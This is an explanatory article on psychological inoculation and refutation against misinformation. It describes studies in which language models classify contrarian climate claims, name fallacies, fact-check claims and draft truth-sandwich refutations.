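# Using Language Models to Write Inoculation Messages and Refutations Against Misinformation

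## What inoculation and refutation are, and why their supply was limited

Psychological inoculation prepares people for a false or misleading claim before they encounter it. A typical message warns readers that someone may try to mislead them, shows them a short version of the claim, and explains what is wrong with it. The idea comes from vaccination, in which a weakened virus prepares the body for the real one. A refutation is a text that explains why a claim is false, and most inoculation messages are built around one. For about sixty years, experts wrote these texts by hand, one claim at a time. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now draft them in seconds. The rules for judging the drafts come from psychology and mostly predate the models.

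### McGuire's experiments

The psychologist William McGuire started with what he called cultural truisms, beliefs that nobody around his students disputed, such as that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. He reasoned that people who hold a truism have never had to defend it, so they are very sure of it but easy to talk out of it, much as someone who grew up in a germ-free room would be healthy but vulnerable to infection.

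McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested this on 168 students at the University of Illinois. They read essays of about 600 words on four health truisms, then marked their belief on a scale from 1 to 15. With no essay, belief averaged 12.44. A strong attack, written to sound like modern research, lowered it to 9.94. When students first read a refutation of the same arguments, belief after the attack averaged 12.16, close to the level with no essay. Essays that only gave reasons in favor of the truism raised belief to 13.48 when no attack followed, but they protected it much less, and belief after an attack averaged 10.54.

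However, the refutation did not protect against arguments it had not covered. When the attack used such arguments, belief dropped to 9.96. Adding supportive arguments to the refutation closed most of that gap. Earlier experiments, which left two days or a week between refutation and attack, had found protection against new arguments too, and McGuire guessed that people need time to collect reasons of their own. He also tried putting the attack before the refutation, which worked about equally well. This study took place within a single two-hour session, and McGuire doubted that the results would carry over to beliefs people already argue about.

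The central finding has held up. In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated the first inoculation experiment, which McGuire had run with Demetrios Papageorgis, on 679 students at Dutch universities. The attack came two to seven days after the treatment. On a 15-point scale, belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.22 among untreated ones and 2.40 among those who had read only supportive arguments. Inoculation therefore prevented a little more than a third of the loss seen without treatment. On one of the two topics, antibiotics, the advantage over no treatment could have been due to chance. The team also had trouble finding truisms. When they tested McGuire's originals on a group of students, average belief ranged from 6.25 to 11.73 on the same scale.

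### Prebunking and debunking one rumor

Researchers revived inoculation in the 2010s as a defense against misinformation, which usually concerns beliefs that are already contested. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, divides an inoculation message into a forewarning that an attack on people's belief is coming and a refutation that answers the attack in advance. The dose of falsehood is weak because it is brief and comes with its answer.

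Suppose that the United States vaccinates ten million people against a new disease, and a post claims that the shot is killing people because thousands died within two weeks of getting it. The number of deaths could well be accurate, since roughly 3,500 of any ten million Americans die in an average two weeks, with or without a vaccine. A health agency that explains this before the rumor reaches people is prebunking. If it explains the same thing to people who have already seen the post, perhaps in nearly identical words, it is debunking. A correction is a refutation that anyone publishes where people who meet the false claim will see it, such as directly under the post. Corrections can be hard to classify as one or the other, as Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction*, because readers probably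 notice a "false" tag before they read a post and the explanation below it afterwards. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* notes that some writers also use "prebunking" for any advance warning or label, even one that doesn't include and refute an example of the misinformation.

It is unsettled whether prebunking or debunking works better. The APA statement recommends prebunking as the first line of defense, and cites a review that found it had larger effects against conspiracy theories. The experiments that Ecker and colleagues collected had mixed results. In a climate change experiment, fact-based debunking worked better than fact-based prebunking, while messages that exposed faulty logic worked equally well before and after the misinformation. McGuire had also found no difference between the two timings.

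The agency's message about the vaccine rumor is topic-specific inoculation, since it deals with a particular claim on one subject. The agency could instead use technique-based inoculation, which teaches people to notice a misleading method on any subject. Here the method is treating whatever happened after an event as a result of it. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) tested the technique-based approach on climate change with 714 Americans. Some read a mock news article that gave equal space to climate scientists and contrarians, a practice called false balance. All of them then estimated what share of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet; the true figure is around 97%. The average estimate was 68.9% among people who had not read the article and 63.5% among those who had. A third group first read how the tobacco industry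 had staged a fake scientific debate, and their average after the same article was 70.0%, so the lesson cancelled the article's effect even though it was about a different subject. Telling people the 97% figure beforehand worked better on this factual question, raising the average estimate to 86.1%.

### Why a false claim outlasts its retraction

Most advice on how to write a refutation goes back to the experiments in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994). Participants read a news report about a warehouse fire in short installments. An early installment implied that carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders had caused the fire, and a later one said that the warehouse had held no such materials. When asked afterwards what could have caused the explosions, people still blamed the paint and gas, even when they clearly remembered the correction. Psychologists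 call this the continued influence effect.

A retracted claim stays in memory and competes with its correction. A bare retraction ("there were no gas cylinders") also leaves the fire without a cause, while the old explanation is still available. Johnson and Seifert found that the effect shrank when the report supplied another plausible cause, such as arson. This is why debunking guides recommend a replacement fact, a true account that explains whatever the false one explained.

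A replacement fact helps, but its effect is limited. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2018) reran the warehouse story online with 78 Americans. Both kinds of correction reduced references to paint and gas, but the sample could not show that the correction mentioning arson worked better than the bare retraction. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) similarly concludes from the wider literature that an alternative explanation weakens the effect but often fails to remove it. In its own experiment with 435 participants, a retraction from a credible journalist worked better than one from a dubious blogger, but only if readers learned the source before reading the retraction.

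Warnings also help only partially. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that people relied less on a retracted claim when they were given a detailed warning about this effect at the outset. A vague reminder that the media do not always check their facts helped less. A forewarning probably needs to be specific to be worth including.

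### Repetition and the backfire scare

Repetition makes both true and false claims feel truer, even to people who know better. This is called the illusory truth effect. Ecker and colleagues report that people who have already seen the sentence "Deer meat is called veal" find it more believable the next time, even if they know that the word is venison. The first few exposures increase belief the most, according to van der Linden and colleagues.

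A refutation has to mention the claim it refutes, and for years people worried that this repetition might make the myth more widely believed. Because of this supposed "familiarity backfire effect", journalists and educators were firmly advised to avoid repeating a myth as far as possible. The evidence for the effect was thin. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* traces the only clear demonstration to an unpublished manuscript about a "myths vs. facts" flyer on the flu vaccine, in which people misremembered many of the myths as facts half an hour later. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated a 2017 vaccine experiment that had reported backfire, and did not find it again. The new study also measured belief beforehand, used more reliable multi-question scales and added a condition that listed the myths without any facts, which should have been the format most likely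 to backfire. An eye-tracking experiment, *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, found something close to the opposite of backfire, with readers relying less on a retracted claim when the correction explicitly reminded them of it.

Researchers also thought a correction could backfire by offending someone's politics. In 2005 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler tried to correct the belief that inspectors had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and conservatives believed it more firmly afterward. A year later the same kind of correction worked on conservatives as intended. *Processing political misinformation* reports two experiments from the Trump era that tested for this worldview backfire and found none. As late as 2017, Cook and colleagues treated backfire as a known hazard of correcting people, but the APA statement now calls it fairly rare. A writer can therefore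 name the myth once, next to the reasons it is wrong.

### The recommended form

These findings support a standard layout, which *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Cook and BaerbelW, 2020) presents as fact, myth, fallacy, fact. It is also called a truth sandwich. The example below applies it to the vaccine rumor, assuming the agency has checked its records and found no excess deaths.

| Part | Text |
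|---|---|
| Fact | Vaccinated people are dying no more often than unvaccinated people of the same age. |
| Myth | A misleading post blames the vaccine for thousands of deaths within two weeks of the shot. |
| Fallacy | The post counts every death after a shot as a death from the shot. Among ten million Americans, about 3,500 die in any two weeks, mostly of heart disease, cancer and other ordinary causes. |
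| Fact | The death rate is the same with the vaccine and without it. |

Opening with the fact lets the writer choose the subject instead of taking it from the rumor. The myth appears once, with a warning attached. The fallacy line supplies the replacement explanation and names a trick that readers may recognize elsewhere. The message ends with the fact so that it is the last thing people process. The exact order may not matter much, since van der Linden and colleagues cite evidence that corrections work equally well whether the myth or the fact comes first, and the handbook allows writers to start with the error when the truth is too complicated to put in a sentence. There is much stronger support for including detail about *why* the claim is wrong.

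A refutation can also do harm while lowering belief in its target. If the agency taught people to dismiss every report of vaccine injury, they would reject the rumor but also the true finding that Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine caused rare blood clots. Researchers therefore measure discernment, the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones. If readers rate true claims at 70 out of 100 and false ones at 40, a treatment that lowers these ratings to 60 and 30 makes readers more suspicious of everything but no better at telling true from false, because the gap is still 30. Some prebunking experiments have made people slightly more doubtful of real news. Van der Linden and colleagues note that this may come partly from tests that show people more false items than true ones, and that a recent meta-analysis found inoculation improves discernment overall.

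### Cheap claims, expensive refutations

Anyone with a phone can post the vaccine rumor in a minute. Answering it takes longer, because the writer has to learn how many people die in two weeks, find out whether vaccinated people are dying more often, work out where the argument goes wrong, and explain all of that in a few plain sentences under a name that readers trust. A new rumor, about fertility for example, needs different facts, so most of the work starts again. Van der Linden and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry, because people can make and spread false claims faster than fact-checkers can address them one by one. They also review studies in which the protection from an inoculation message lasts at least a week, and can last three months or more if someone keeps sending short reminders.

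Practitioners dealt with the limited supply by choosing which claims to address. Ecker and colleagues advise them to spend their resources on claims that many people have heard and that could do harm, and to leave the rest alone.

Technique-based inoculation offered a way around the shortage, because one lesson about cherry picking or false balance covers many claims. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* describes it as more scalable for that reason. But public concern is usually about a specific rumor, which calls for a specific answer. Fransen and colleagues add that a person may recognize an article as manipulative and still believe some of it, whereas topic-specific inoculation strengthens the belief that the misinformation challenges. They also concede that topic-specific inoculation is harder to put into practice, because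 each message fits only one topic.

John Cook, a cognitive scientist who founded the climate website Skeptical Science, has proposed dividing the work of countering misinformation into four steps: detect, deconstruct, debunk and deploy. He described them in Monash Lens' *Fighting back against climate misinformation, and the damage being done*, and *Identifying Flawed Reasoning in Contrarian Claims about Climate Change* (Flack, Cook and colleagues, 2026) defines them more fully. The scheme was meant to get computer scientists, philosophers and psychologists working on the same problem, and a machine would have to carry out the same steps.

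Detection means finding the false claims that are circulating and deciding which ones are worth answering. Cook mentions surveys and social media monitoring as ways to do this. Cook's own team trained software that finds climate claims and sorts them into categories.

To deconstruct an argument, an analyst writes out its premises and conclusion, checks whether the conclusion follows, adds any unstated premise the argument needs, and then asks whether each premise is true. In the vaccine rumor, the unstated premise is that the people who died would have lived without the shot. A fact-checker who looked only at the number of deaths could find it accurate and miss this error. Flack and colleagues had to add unstated premises to 91% of the climate claims they analyzed, and those premises exposed the bad reasoning.

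In Cook's scheme, debunking is the writing step, which turns the analysis into a text that people will understand and remember. Software that would take a claim all the way to a published fact-check has been a goal since at least 2015, when computer scientists called it the "holy grail" of the field.

Deployment means getting the text to enough of the people who need it. Cook, who spent years refining debunking techniques in the laboratory, asks what the point is if nobody can use them at scale. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* reports that fact-checks on social media often miss the people most vulnerable to misinformation. One reason, according to the APA statement, is that people inclined to believe a false claim tend to avoid its correction.

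## Finding and sorting the false claims on a topic

Detection is the first of Cook's four steps. A program has to collect text on the topic, pick out the passages that make a claim, and match each claim against a list of known false ones. It can then name the fallacy, which Cook places in a later step, deconstruction. Researchers have built software for each of these tasks for climate change and compared its answers with those of human readers.

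### Spotting a claim

Most text on a topic contains nothing worth checking. ClaimBuster, a collection of statements from presidential debates, sorts them into those that state no fact, those that state a fact nobody needs to check, and those worth checking. With the vaccine rumor, "I'm nervous about my shot" belongs to the first group, "I got my shot on Tuesday" to the second, and "thousands died within two weeks of the shot" to the third. According to *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), researchers have worked less on telling the last two groups apart than on finding factual claims.

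A team can build such a detector by fine-tuning an existing model (training it further on labeled examples) or by giving written instructions to a general model, the kind behind a chatbot. In the CheckThat! competitions, fine-tuned systems have consistently beaten prompted ones, although a 2024 study found that prompting did as well on most datasets. *MultiCW* (Hyben, Kula and colleagues, 2026) compared three fine-tuned models with 15 general ones on texts in 16 languages. The fine-tuned models consistently did better, and they held up well on languages and topics outside their training. However, the general models were given no examples, and half of the texts were worth checking, probably a far larger share than on a social network.

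### The CARDS list of climate claims

Many false claims repeat old ones, so a program can often recognize them. The best-known tool for this is CARDS (Computer-Assisted Recognition of Denial and Skepticism). To build its list of claims, Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, started from the myths listed on Skeptical Science. They then read thousands of paragraphs from conservative think tanks and contrarian blogs, adding and merging claims until the list settled. The final list has five main claims, 27 sub-claims and 49 finer ones.

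The team also trained a classifier to assign paragraphs to these claims. Researchers grade a classifier by its precision, the share of its labels that are right, and its recall, the share of real cases it finds. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is low if either one is low, and a perfect score is 1. Most of the scores below are averages of the F1 scores for each category, so rare claims count as much as common ones.

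| Main claim | Some of its sub-claims | Classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming is not happening | Ice isn't melting; the weather is cold | 0.86 |
| Human greenhouse gases are not the cause | It's natural cycles | 0.85 |
| Climate impacts are not bad | CO2 is not a pollutant; species are benefiting | 0.91 |
| Climate solutions won't work | Policies are harmful; clean energy won't work | 0.74 |
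| The climate movement or science is unreliable | Models and data are unsound; activists are alarmist | 0.78 |

People also found it hard to label the training paragraphs. In a pilot with 60 undergraduates, agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The team then recruited 30 volunteers from Skeptical Science who knew the science well. On test paragraphs with known answers, these volunteers correctly labeled 86% to 97% of the contrarian ones, depending on the claim. But they also labeled half of the paragraphs that made no contrarian claim as contrarian.

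The finished classifier combined RoBERTa, a language model much smaller than the ones behind chatbots, with a simple statistical model based on word frequencies. Its average F1 on the sub-claims was 0.79. The team acknowledged that it worked only on text already known to come from contrarian sources and could not reliably distinguish a contrarian statement from a mainstream one on the same subject.

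### General models against the specialist

Allaham, Lokmanoglu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLMs for Governance with Human Oversight*, tested whether general models could do this job without special training. They based their prompts on the CARDS coding manual and gave them to 11 open-weight models and 5 proprietary ones. Each model sorted the 2,904 paragraphs of the CARDS test set, and the team scored it on the main claims only.

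GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reached an F1 of 0.75, GPT-4 0.74, Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.67 and GPT-3.5 0.53. The CARDS classifier scored 0.77. GPT-4o found 84% of the real claims and CARDS found 75%, but only 70% of GPT-4o's labels were correct, compared with 82% for CARDS. The best open model, Mistral-7B, scored 0.28. That score should be treated with some caution because the open models were small enough to run on Google Colab, a rented computing service, and some repeatedly gave answers in the wrong format. The team replaced unusable answers with random labels.

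The comparison with CARDS may also be less fair than it looks. The precision, recall and F1 that Allaham and colleagues report for CARDS are identical to the figures published in 2021 for the harder task of telling *sub-claims* apart. If they took the scores from there, they understated how well CARDS performs, since its published scores on the five main claims average 0.83.

The team then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, the weakest of the proprietary models, on 23,436 labeled CARDS paragraphs. This cost $106.65 and raised the model's F1 from 0.53 to 0.84.

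To see whether the result held outside think tanks and blogs, they collected English-language climate articles from American sites, choosing those that drew the most likes, shares and comments on Facebook and X in 2022. They kept the 71,175 articles from outlets with poor credibility ratings or a strong right-wing bias. Two climate communication researchers, each with over 20 years of experience, labeled 914 paragraphs from these articles. The experts agreed with each other at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. The fine-tuned model also agreed with their final labels at 0.89, and CARDS at 0.66. All these scores are for the same paragraphs, so this test is better evidence for the cheap fine-tuned model than the first one. But half of the sample were paragraphs the model itself had flagged. If it flagged far fewer than half of all paragraphs, which seems likely, the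 sample underrepresents the claims it missed and makes its recall look better than it was.

It also tended to misclassify statements about the effects of climate change on animals and plants as denial. Only 8 of the 14 paragraphs it labeled "climate impacts are not bad" belonged in that category.

### What newer models have changed

By 2026 a general model had overtaken a specialist on this kind of task. In *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*, Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026) revised the CARDS list, allowed a paragraph to carry several labels, and tested models on 2,151 paragraphs from speeches in the US Congress. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored an F1 of 0.881 from instructions alone, compared with 0.852 for a specialist the team fine-tuned from GPT-4o-mini and 0.671 for GPT-4o. Sonnet 3.7 dates from early 2025, so the comparison probably understates what current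 models can do. But the specialist cost about a tenth as much to run, and the team chose it to label all 110,837 climate paragraphs.

Small open models have improved as well. *ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which teams sorted social media claims into the CARDS sub-claims. Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, had the best average F1 across categories, 0.625, when prompted to reason step by step. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 0.583, though it got more individual claims right because it did better on the common categories. The step-by-step reasoning used roughly 25 times as much energy as plain prompting. Across all the systems, about 16% of claims were put under the wrong main claim, and the most common wrong answer was that a claim contained no disinformation.

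### Naming the fallacy

CARDS identifies what a claim is about, but the fallacy line of a truth sandwich needs to explain how the argument misleads. To identify this, Zanartu, Cook and colleagues (2024) used the FLICC framework in *Detecting Fallacies in Climate Misinformation*. FLICC stands for five methods that people use to deny scientific findings: fake experts, logical fallacies, impossible expectations, cherry picking and conspiracy theories. They trained a model to assign one of twelve fallacies to a passage, and it achieved an average F1 of 0.73 on 256 test passages.

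| Fallacy | What it means | FLICC detector's F1 | GPT-4's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake experts | Presenting an unqualified person as an authority | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Anecdote | Using a personal experience or isolated example as proof | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Conspiracy theory | Proposing a secret plan to hide the truth | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Cherry picking | Citing data that fit and ignoring data that don't | 0.77 | 0.13 |
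| Slothful induction | Ignoring the relevant evidence altogether | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| False equivalence | Treating two different things as the same | 0.43 | 0.15 |

A detector can spot an anecdote from the wording alone, but detecting slothful induction requires information about the evidence the writer left out. The perfect score for fake experts seems less impressive because that fallacy had some of the fewest examples.

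GPT-4 labeled 32% of the passages correctly and Gemini 1.0 Pro about 20%, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 14%. These scores are weak evidence about today's models, because both models date from around the start of 2024 and the prompt listed the names of the fallacies without defining them. The missing definitions might explain why GPT-4 called 84 of the 256 passages "oversimplification". A newer approach, *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026), has language models extract the logical pattern behind each fallacy and use it to classify new sentences, but it draws its patterns from a single dataset of fairly simple sentences.

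Real misinformation often contains more than one fallacy. Zanartu and colleagues give the example of the claim that there is no evidence CO2 drove temperature over the last 400,000 years. This claim ignores the evidence, and it also assumes that either CO2 drives temperature or temperature drives CO2, when both can happen. Their detector returns only one label, and they point out that even if it returned both, there is very little research on how a correction should deal with several fallacies at once. Systems that write refutations from CARDS and FLICC labels have the same problem.

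### Deciding whether a claim is false

A claim that matches nothing on a list still has to be judged true or false, and models are unreliable when they judge recent claims from memory. In *CommunityFact*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) built a test from Community Notes, the system on X in which contributors propose and rate short corrections to posts. They turned the notes and posts into standalone true or false claims about politics and finance in five languages, and gave the most recent ones to ten models. Without web access, the best model scored 71.6 out of 100. Web search made much more difference than anything else, raising Grok 4.3 from 53.9 to 83.8 and GPT-5-nano from 38.1 to 75.6. Reasoning at length without evidence helped some models and made others worse.

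Scores as high as 83.8 are hard to interpret because the labels are imperfect. When the team independently judged a sample of the claims, they agreed with the labels on 90.3% of them. Many of the disagreements were about contested questions, such as the status of Kashmir.

Newer models also fail differently, often by declining to give a verdict. When *LiveFact* (2026) gave frontier models evidence that contradicted a false claim, they called the claim real in only three cases (0.22%), and most of their errors were refusals to commit to a verdict. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in open models, using the same packet of evidence for each model on 300 real claims. A model with 9 billion parameters judged 186 claims correctly, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family judged only 156 correctly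 because it declined to decide far more often. The larger model was no more accurate when it did decide. Asking the smaller model five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, and taking the majority answer gave 196 correct verdicts. However, when the researchers removed the relevant evidence and left only unrelated passages, the systems still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims.

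ClimateCheck required systems to find scientific abstracts relevant to a climate claim and classify each one as supporting or refuting it. The best system scored an F1 of 0.74. Recognizing refutations was the hardest part, and one system misclassified 39% of the refuting abstracts as supporting the claim. A writer who relied on that system could endorse a myth by mistake. Leippold, Vaghefi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated fact-checking of climate claims with large language models*, had models debate each claim using authoritative, up-to-date sources to make the verdicts more reliable, and they report a significant improvement.

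### Why most flags can be wrong

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how common false posts are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of false posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 1% of 10,000 posts are false, it flags 90 of the 100 false posts and 495 of the 9,900 others, so only about 15% of its 585 flags are correct. If 10% of the posts were false, it would flag 900 false posts and 450 others, and 67% of its flags would be correct.

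Catching more of the false posts would barely help. If the detector caught all 100 with the same false alarm rate, still only 17% of the posts it flagged would be false. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1%, without catching any more false posts, would raise that share from 15% to 48%. This problem doesn't show up on a balanced benchmark, where half the passages are false, so a detector with a high F1 there can still wrongly flag many posts in practice.

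False claims are rare. Even when the CARDS team drew 31,000 paragraphs at random from think tanks and blogs known for climate contrarianism, 93% made no explicit contrarian claim.

Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, encountered this problem in Reddit posts about cancer. They first had cancer specialists judge 400 posts, 200 of which several language models had all flagged as misinformation. The specialists found misinformation in only 161 of the 400, so at least 39 of the 200 flagged posts were false alarms. The team then ran its selected models on about 133,000 posts and kept only the 1,730 (1.29%) that all of them flagged. Requiring agreement should reduce false alarms, but it also excludes every real case that any one of the models missed.

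Another remedy is to narrow the pool of articles before running the detector. Allaham and colleagues kept only the 8.6% of articles that came from outlets with low credibility or a strong bias. False claims are more common in these outlets, so a larger share of the flags should be correct. However, this method misses any false claims in respected newspapers.

### Listed claims and new ones

Matching claims against a list lets people writing refutations prepare an answer before a claim turns up again. But a list can cover only the kinds of claims that appear in the texts used to build it. The original CARDS classifier left out claims about human health because they were so rare in the think tank and blog material. When Allaham and colleagues' experts read the social media articles, they found a substantial number of false health claims, which the fine-tuned model had no label for.

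Some newer systems combine the two approaches. *Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse* (2026) compares online comments with known climate claims and uses a language model to categorize comments that match none of them closely. The model chooses from seven kinds of climate claim or "not relevant", which it is also told to use for claims that fit none of the seven. A new kind of false climate claim would therefore get the same label as comments that say nothing about climate.

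A program can instead build its own categories. In *Retrieving Climate Change Disinformation by Narrative* (2026), software summarizes the arguments in a body of text without seeing the experts' list. One summary describes the argument that slight warming may be harmless or even beneficial, which is close to the third CARDS claim. This method could help an agency notice a rumor that nobody has listed yet, though a person would still have to check whether it is false.

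### Which claims to answer

Detection will usually find more claims than anyone should answer. Ecker and colleagues advise picking claims that many people have heard and that could do harm, and software is much better at measuring reach than harm. Counting likes and shares, as Allaham and colleagues did, gives a rough idea of reach. For harm, Pessianzadeh and colleagues mention several things that researchers look at, including whether a claim is believable, whether it could spread and whether people could act on it. But their two cancer specialists, who agreed closely on which posts contained misinformation (a kappa of 0.85), agreed much less on how risky each post was (0.30). A model trained on such ratings would be learning from experts who disagree, so a person should probably choose which claims to answer.

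The most common claims can also be the least suited to factual refutation. About a third of contrarian claims in Congress are that climate solutions raise costs. ClimateCheck found that systems could retrieve relevant studies for every type of claim, but had the most trouble recognizing refutations of claims about solutions and about the reliability of science. Arguments about solutions are often about economics or values, which a climate study cannot settle. A scientific abstract is also unlikely to persuade someone who believes that scientists are corrupt.

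Some statements on the lists are true. The 2021 CARDS team did not check the truth of the claims it listed, and it warned that some are misleading only in context. Climate models are uncertain, for example, and it is always cold somewhere. Other items, such as doubts about whether carbon capture works, are common among people who accept mainstream climate science. Coan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that a classifier of this kind cannot detect misinformation on its own, and that its counts are at best an upper limit on how much there is.

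A refutation of a statement that is literally true but misleading should target its conclusion. Fan, Lei and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who says that deaths from extreme weather in the United States have fallen by more than 98% in a century, and that global warming therefore saves lives. A correction that disputed the death figures would be aimed at the wrong part, as would a health agency's denial that thousands of people died within two weeks of a vaccine. Their browser extension, Skeptik, highlights possible fallacies in news articles, words its notes as "This may be an example of" a fallacy, and leaves the decision to the reader. That wording suits a detector with many false alarms. An agency that publishes a refutation under its own name has to be surer, and Coan and colleagues have a person check whether a flagged statement is misleading in context.

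## Writing a refutation

Once someone has picked a claim and established that it misleads people, a language model can draft the refutation. A truth sandwich is only about a hundred words long, but some of its lines are much harder to write than others. The myth line needs only a fair paraphrase, while the facts have to address the myth's actual argument and the fallacy line has to show where that argument goes wrong. The model can take its facts from what it learned in training or from documents that a program supplies.

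*Generative Debunking of Climate Misinformation* (Zanartu, Otmakhova et al., 2024) describes a system that takes a climate myth and writes a truth sandwich to refute it. The system uses the CARDS classifier to sort myths and the FLICC detector to name their fallacies. The team tried three designs, using the simplest with the strongest model and giving the weaker models more outside help.

### Three designs

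The simplest design is one long prompt to GPT-4. The team told the model to act as an expert climate analyst, explained each line of the sandwich, and limited the myth and each fact to 30 words and the fallacy to 40. They asked for a "sticky" fact, one that people remember because, for example, it is concrete or surprising. The prompt also defined FLICC's twelve fallacies and gave one worked example, the same for every myth. GPT-4 had to choose the fallacy itself and take its facts from memory.

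PaLM 2, an older Google model, gave incoherent or badly formatted answers to that prompt, so the team made the prompt more specific. The FLICC detector predicted the myth's fallacy, and the program included only that fallacy's definition. The program also included an example answer written by a misinformation expert on the team, who had taught debunking in an online course with over 51,000 enrollments. The expert had written example answers to 62 myths, and the program chose the one that dealt with the same fallacy and whose myth was closest in meaning to the new one. PaLM 2 still took its facts from memory.

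For Mixtral, an open-weight model, the team split the job into four linked prompts:

1. **Opening fact.** Mixtral rewrites the myth as a question, searches the web, and answers the question in one or two sentences from the top five results. The prompt asks it to prefer facts that contain numbers or come from recognized institutions.
2. **Myth.** Mixtral paraphrases the myth in 30 words or fewer and adds nothing.
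3. **Fallacy.** The program supplies the predicted fallacy, its definition, the most similar expert-written answer and the opening fact. Mixtral writes two sentences that name the fallacy and tie it to the fact.
4. **Closing fact.** CARDS assigns the myth to a category. The program then finds the most similar claim from that category in Climate-FEVER, a public collection of climate claims, and passes on five sentences of stored Wikipedia evidence against it. Mixtral restates the opening fact and can add details from those sentences.

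Each design used a different model, so the test cannot show whether a good or bad result came from the model or the prompts. Zanartu and colleagues expected GPT-4 to do even better with the four linked prompts but did not try it.

### The sunspot claim

One test myth was that sunspots easily explain two centuries of warming, and that many people are therefore worried about cooling. The table summarizes each model's answer without the myth line. Scores run from 1 to 3, and the lay score is the average of three raters.

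| Line | GPT-4, one prompt | PaLM 2, predicted fallacy and matched example | Mixtral, four prompts with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening fact | The sun's output varies slightly over an 11-year cycle, which cannot account for the past century's warming. (Lay 1.33, expert 2) | Sunspots have declined for 40 years while temperatures have risen. (Lay 2, expert 2) | The sun caused only about 0.3°C of the warming over 200 years, according to NASA, and human activity caused most of it. (Lay 3, expert 2) |
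| Fallacy | Single cause: the claim credits sunspots alone and ignores greenhouse gases. (Lay 2.67, expert 2) | The claim ignores evidence that the sun has been cooling and treats it as the only driver. (Lay 1.67, expert 3) | Single cause: the claim credits sunspots with all the warming, when the sun accounts for only 0.3°C. (Lay 3, expert 3) |
| Closing fact | Warming since the Industrial Revolution far exceeds natural variability and points to human activity. (Lay 1.67, expert 2) | Many studies have found that human activity is causing global warming. (Lay 1, expert 1) | The sun's role is minimal, only 0.3°C in 200 years, and human activity caused most of the warming. (Lay 3, expert 2) |

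PaLM 2's closing fact would fit almost any climate myth, and all four raters gave it the lowest score. The opening fact is more useful, because temperatures should have fallen along with the sunspots if sunspots controlled them. However, this fact covers only 40 of the 200 years.

Mixtral used the 0.3°C figure in all three lines because the program passes the opening fact to the later prompts. This keeps the text consistent, but a wrong number from the first search would also appear three times. The lay raters gave Mixtral full marks on every line, but the expert marked both of its facts down to 2, and the team describes the answer as incomplete. None of the three models' answers addressed the suggestion that cooling is coming.

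### How the expert and the lay raters disagreed

The full test covered 20 myths and 60 refutations. Four of the paper's authors rated the refutations without knowing which model wrote each one. One was an expert in climate misinformation. The other three were the "lay raters", although people who help build a debunking system probably know more about the subject than most of the public. A fact earned 3 points if it was accurate, relevant and sticky, 2 if it was accurate and relevant but not sticky, and 1 if it was inaccurate, irrelevant or fallacious. A fallacy line earned 3 for naming the right fallacy and explaining it well, 2 for naming it but explaining it badly, and 1 for getting it wrong.

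| Design | Facts, expert | Facts, lay raters | Fallacy, expert | Fallacy, lay raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one prompt | 2.13 | 2.33 | 2.35 | 2.47 |
| PaLM 2, predicted fallacy and matched example | 1.78 | 1.95 | 2.35 | 2.15 |
| Mixtral, four prompts with web search | 1.75 | 2.41 | 2.40 | 2.60 |

All the models did better on the fallacy than on the facts, which is surprising because people find fallacies hard to identify. PaLM 2 and Mixtral had the help of a fallacy detector, and GPT-4 had a list of fallacy definitions.

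The lay raters thought Mixtral had the best facts, but the expert thought it had the worst. On Mixtral's opening facts, pairs of lay raters gave the same score 55% of the time, while a lay rater and the expert matched only 38% of the time. The lay raters were making the same mistakes, so adding more of them would probably not have brought their average closer to the expert's view.

Some of the mistakes were factual. One test myth held that failed 1970s predictions of an ice age discredit climate science. A model answered that there had been no legitimate predictions of this kind, but there were a handful, including a 1971 paper in *Science* by Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider, who thought an ice age possible under certain conditions. The expert gave the answer 1 point, while the lay raters believed it and scored it well. An accurate answer would have conceded that a few scientists did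 raise the possibility. That sounds weaker but is safer, because anyone who finds the 1971 paper can use it to discredit a flat denial.

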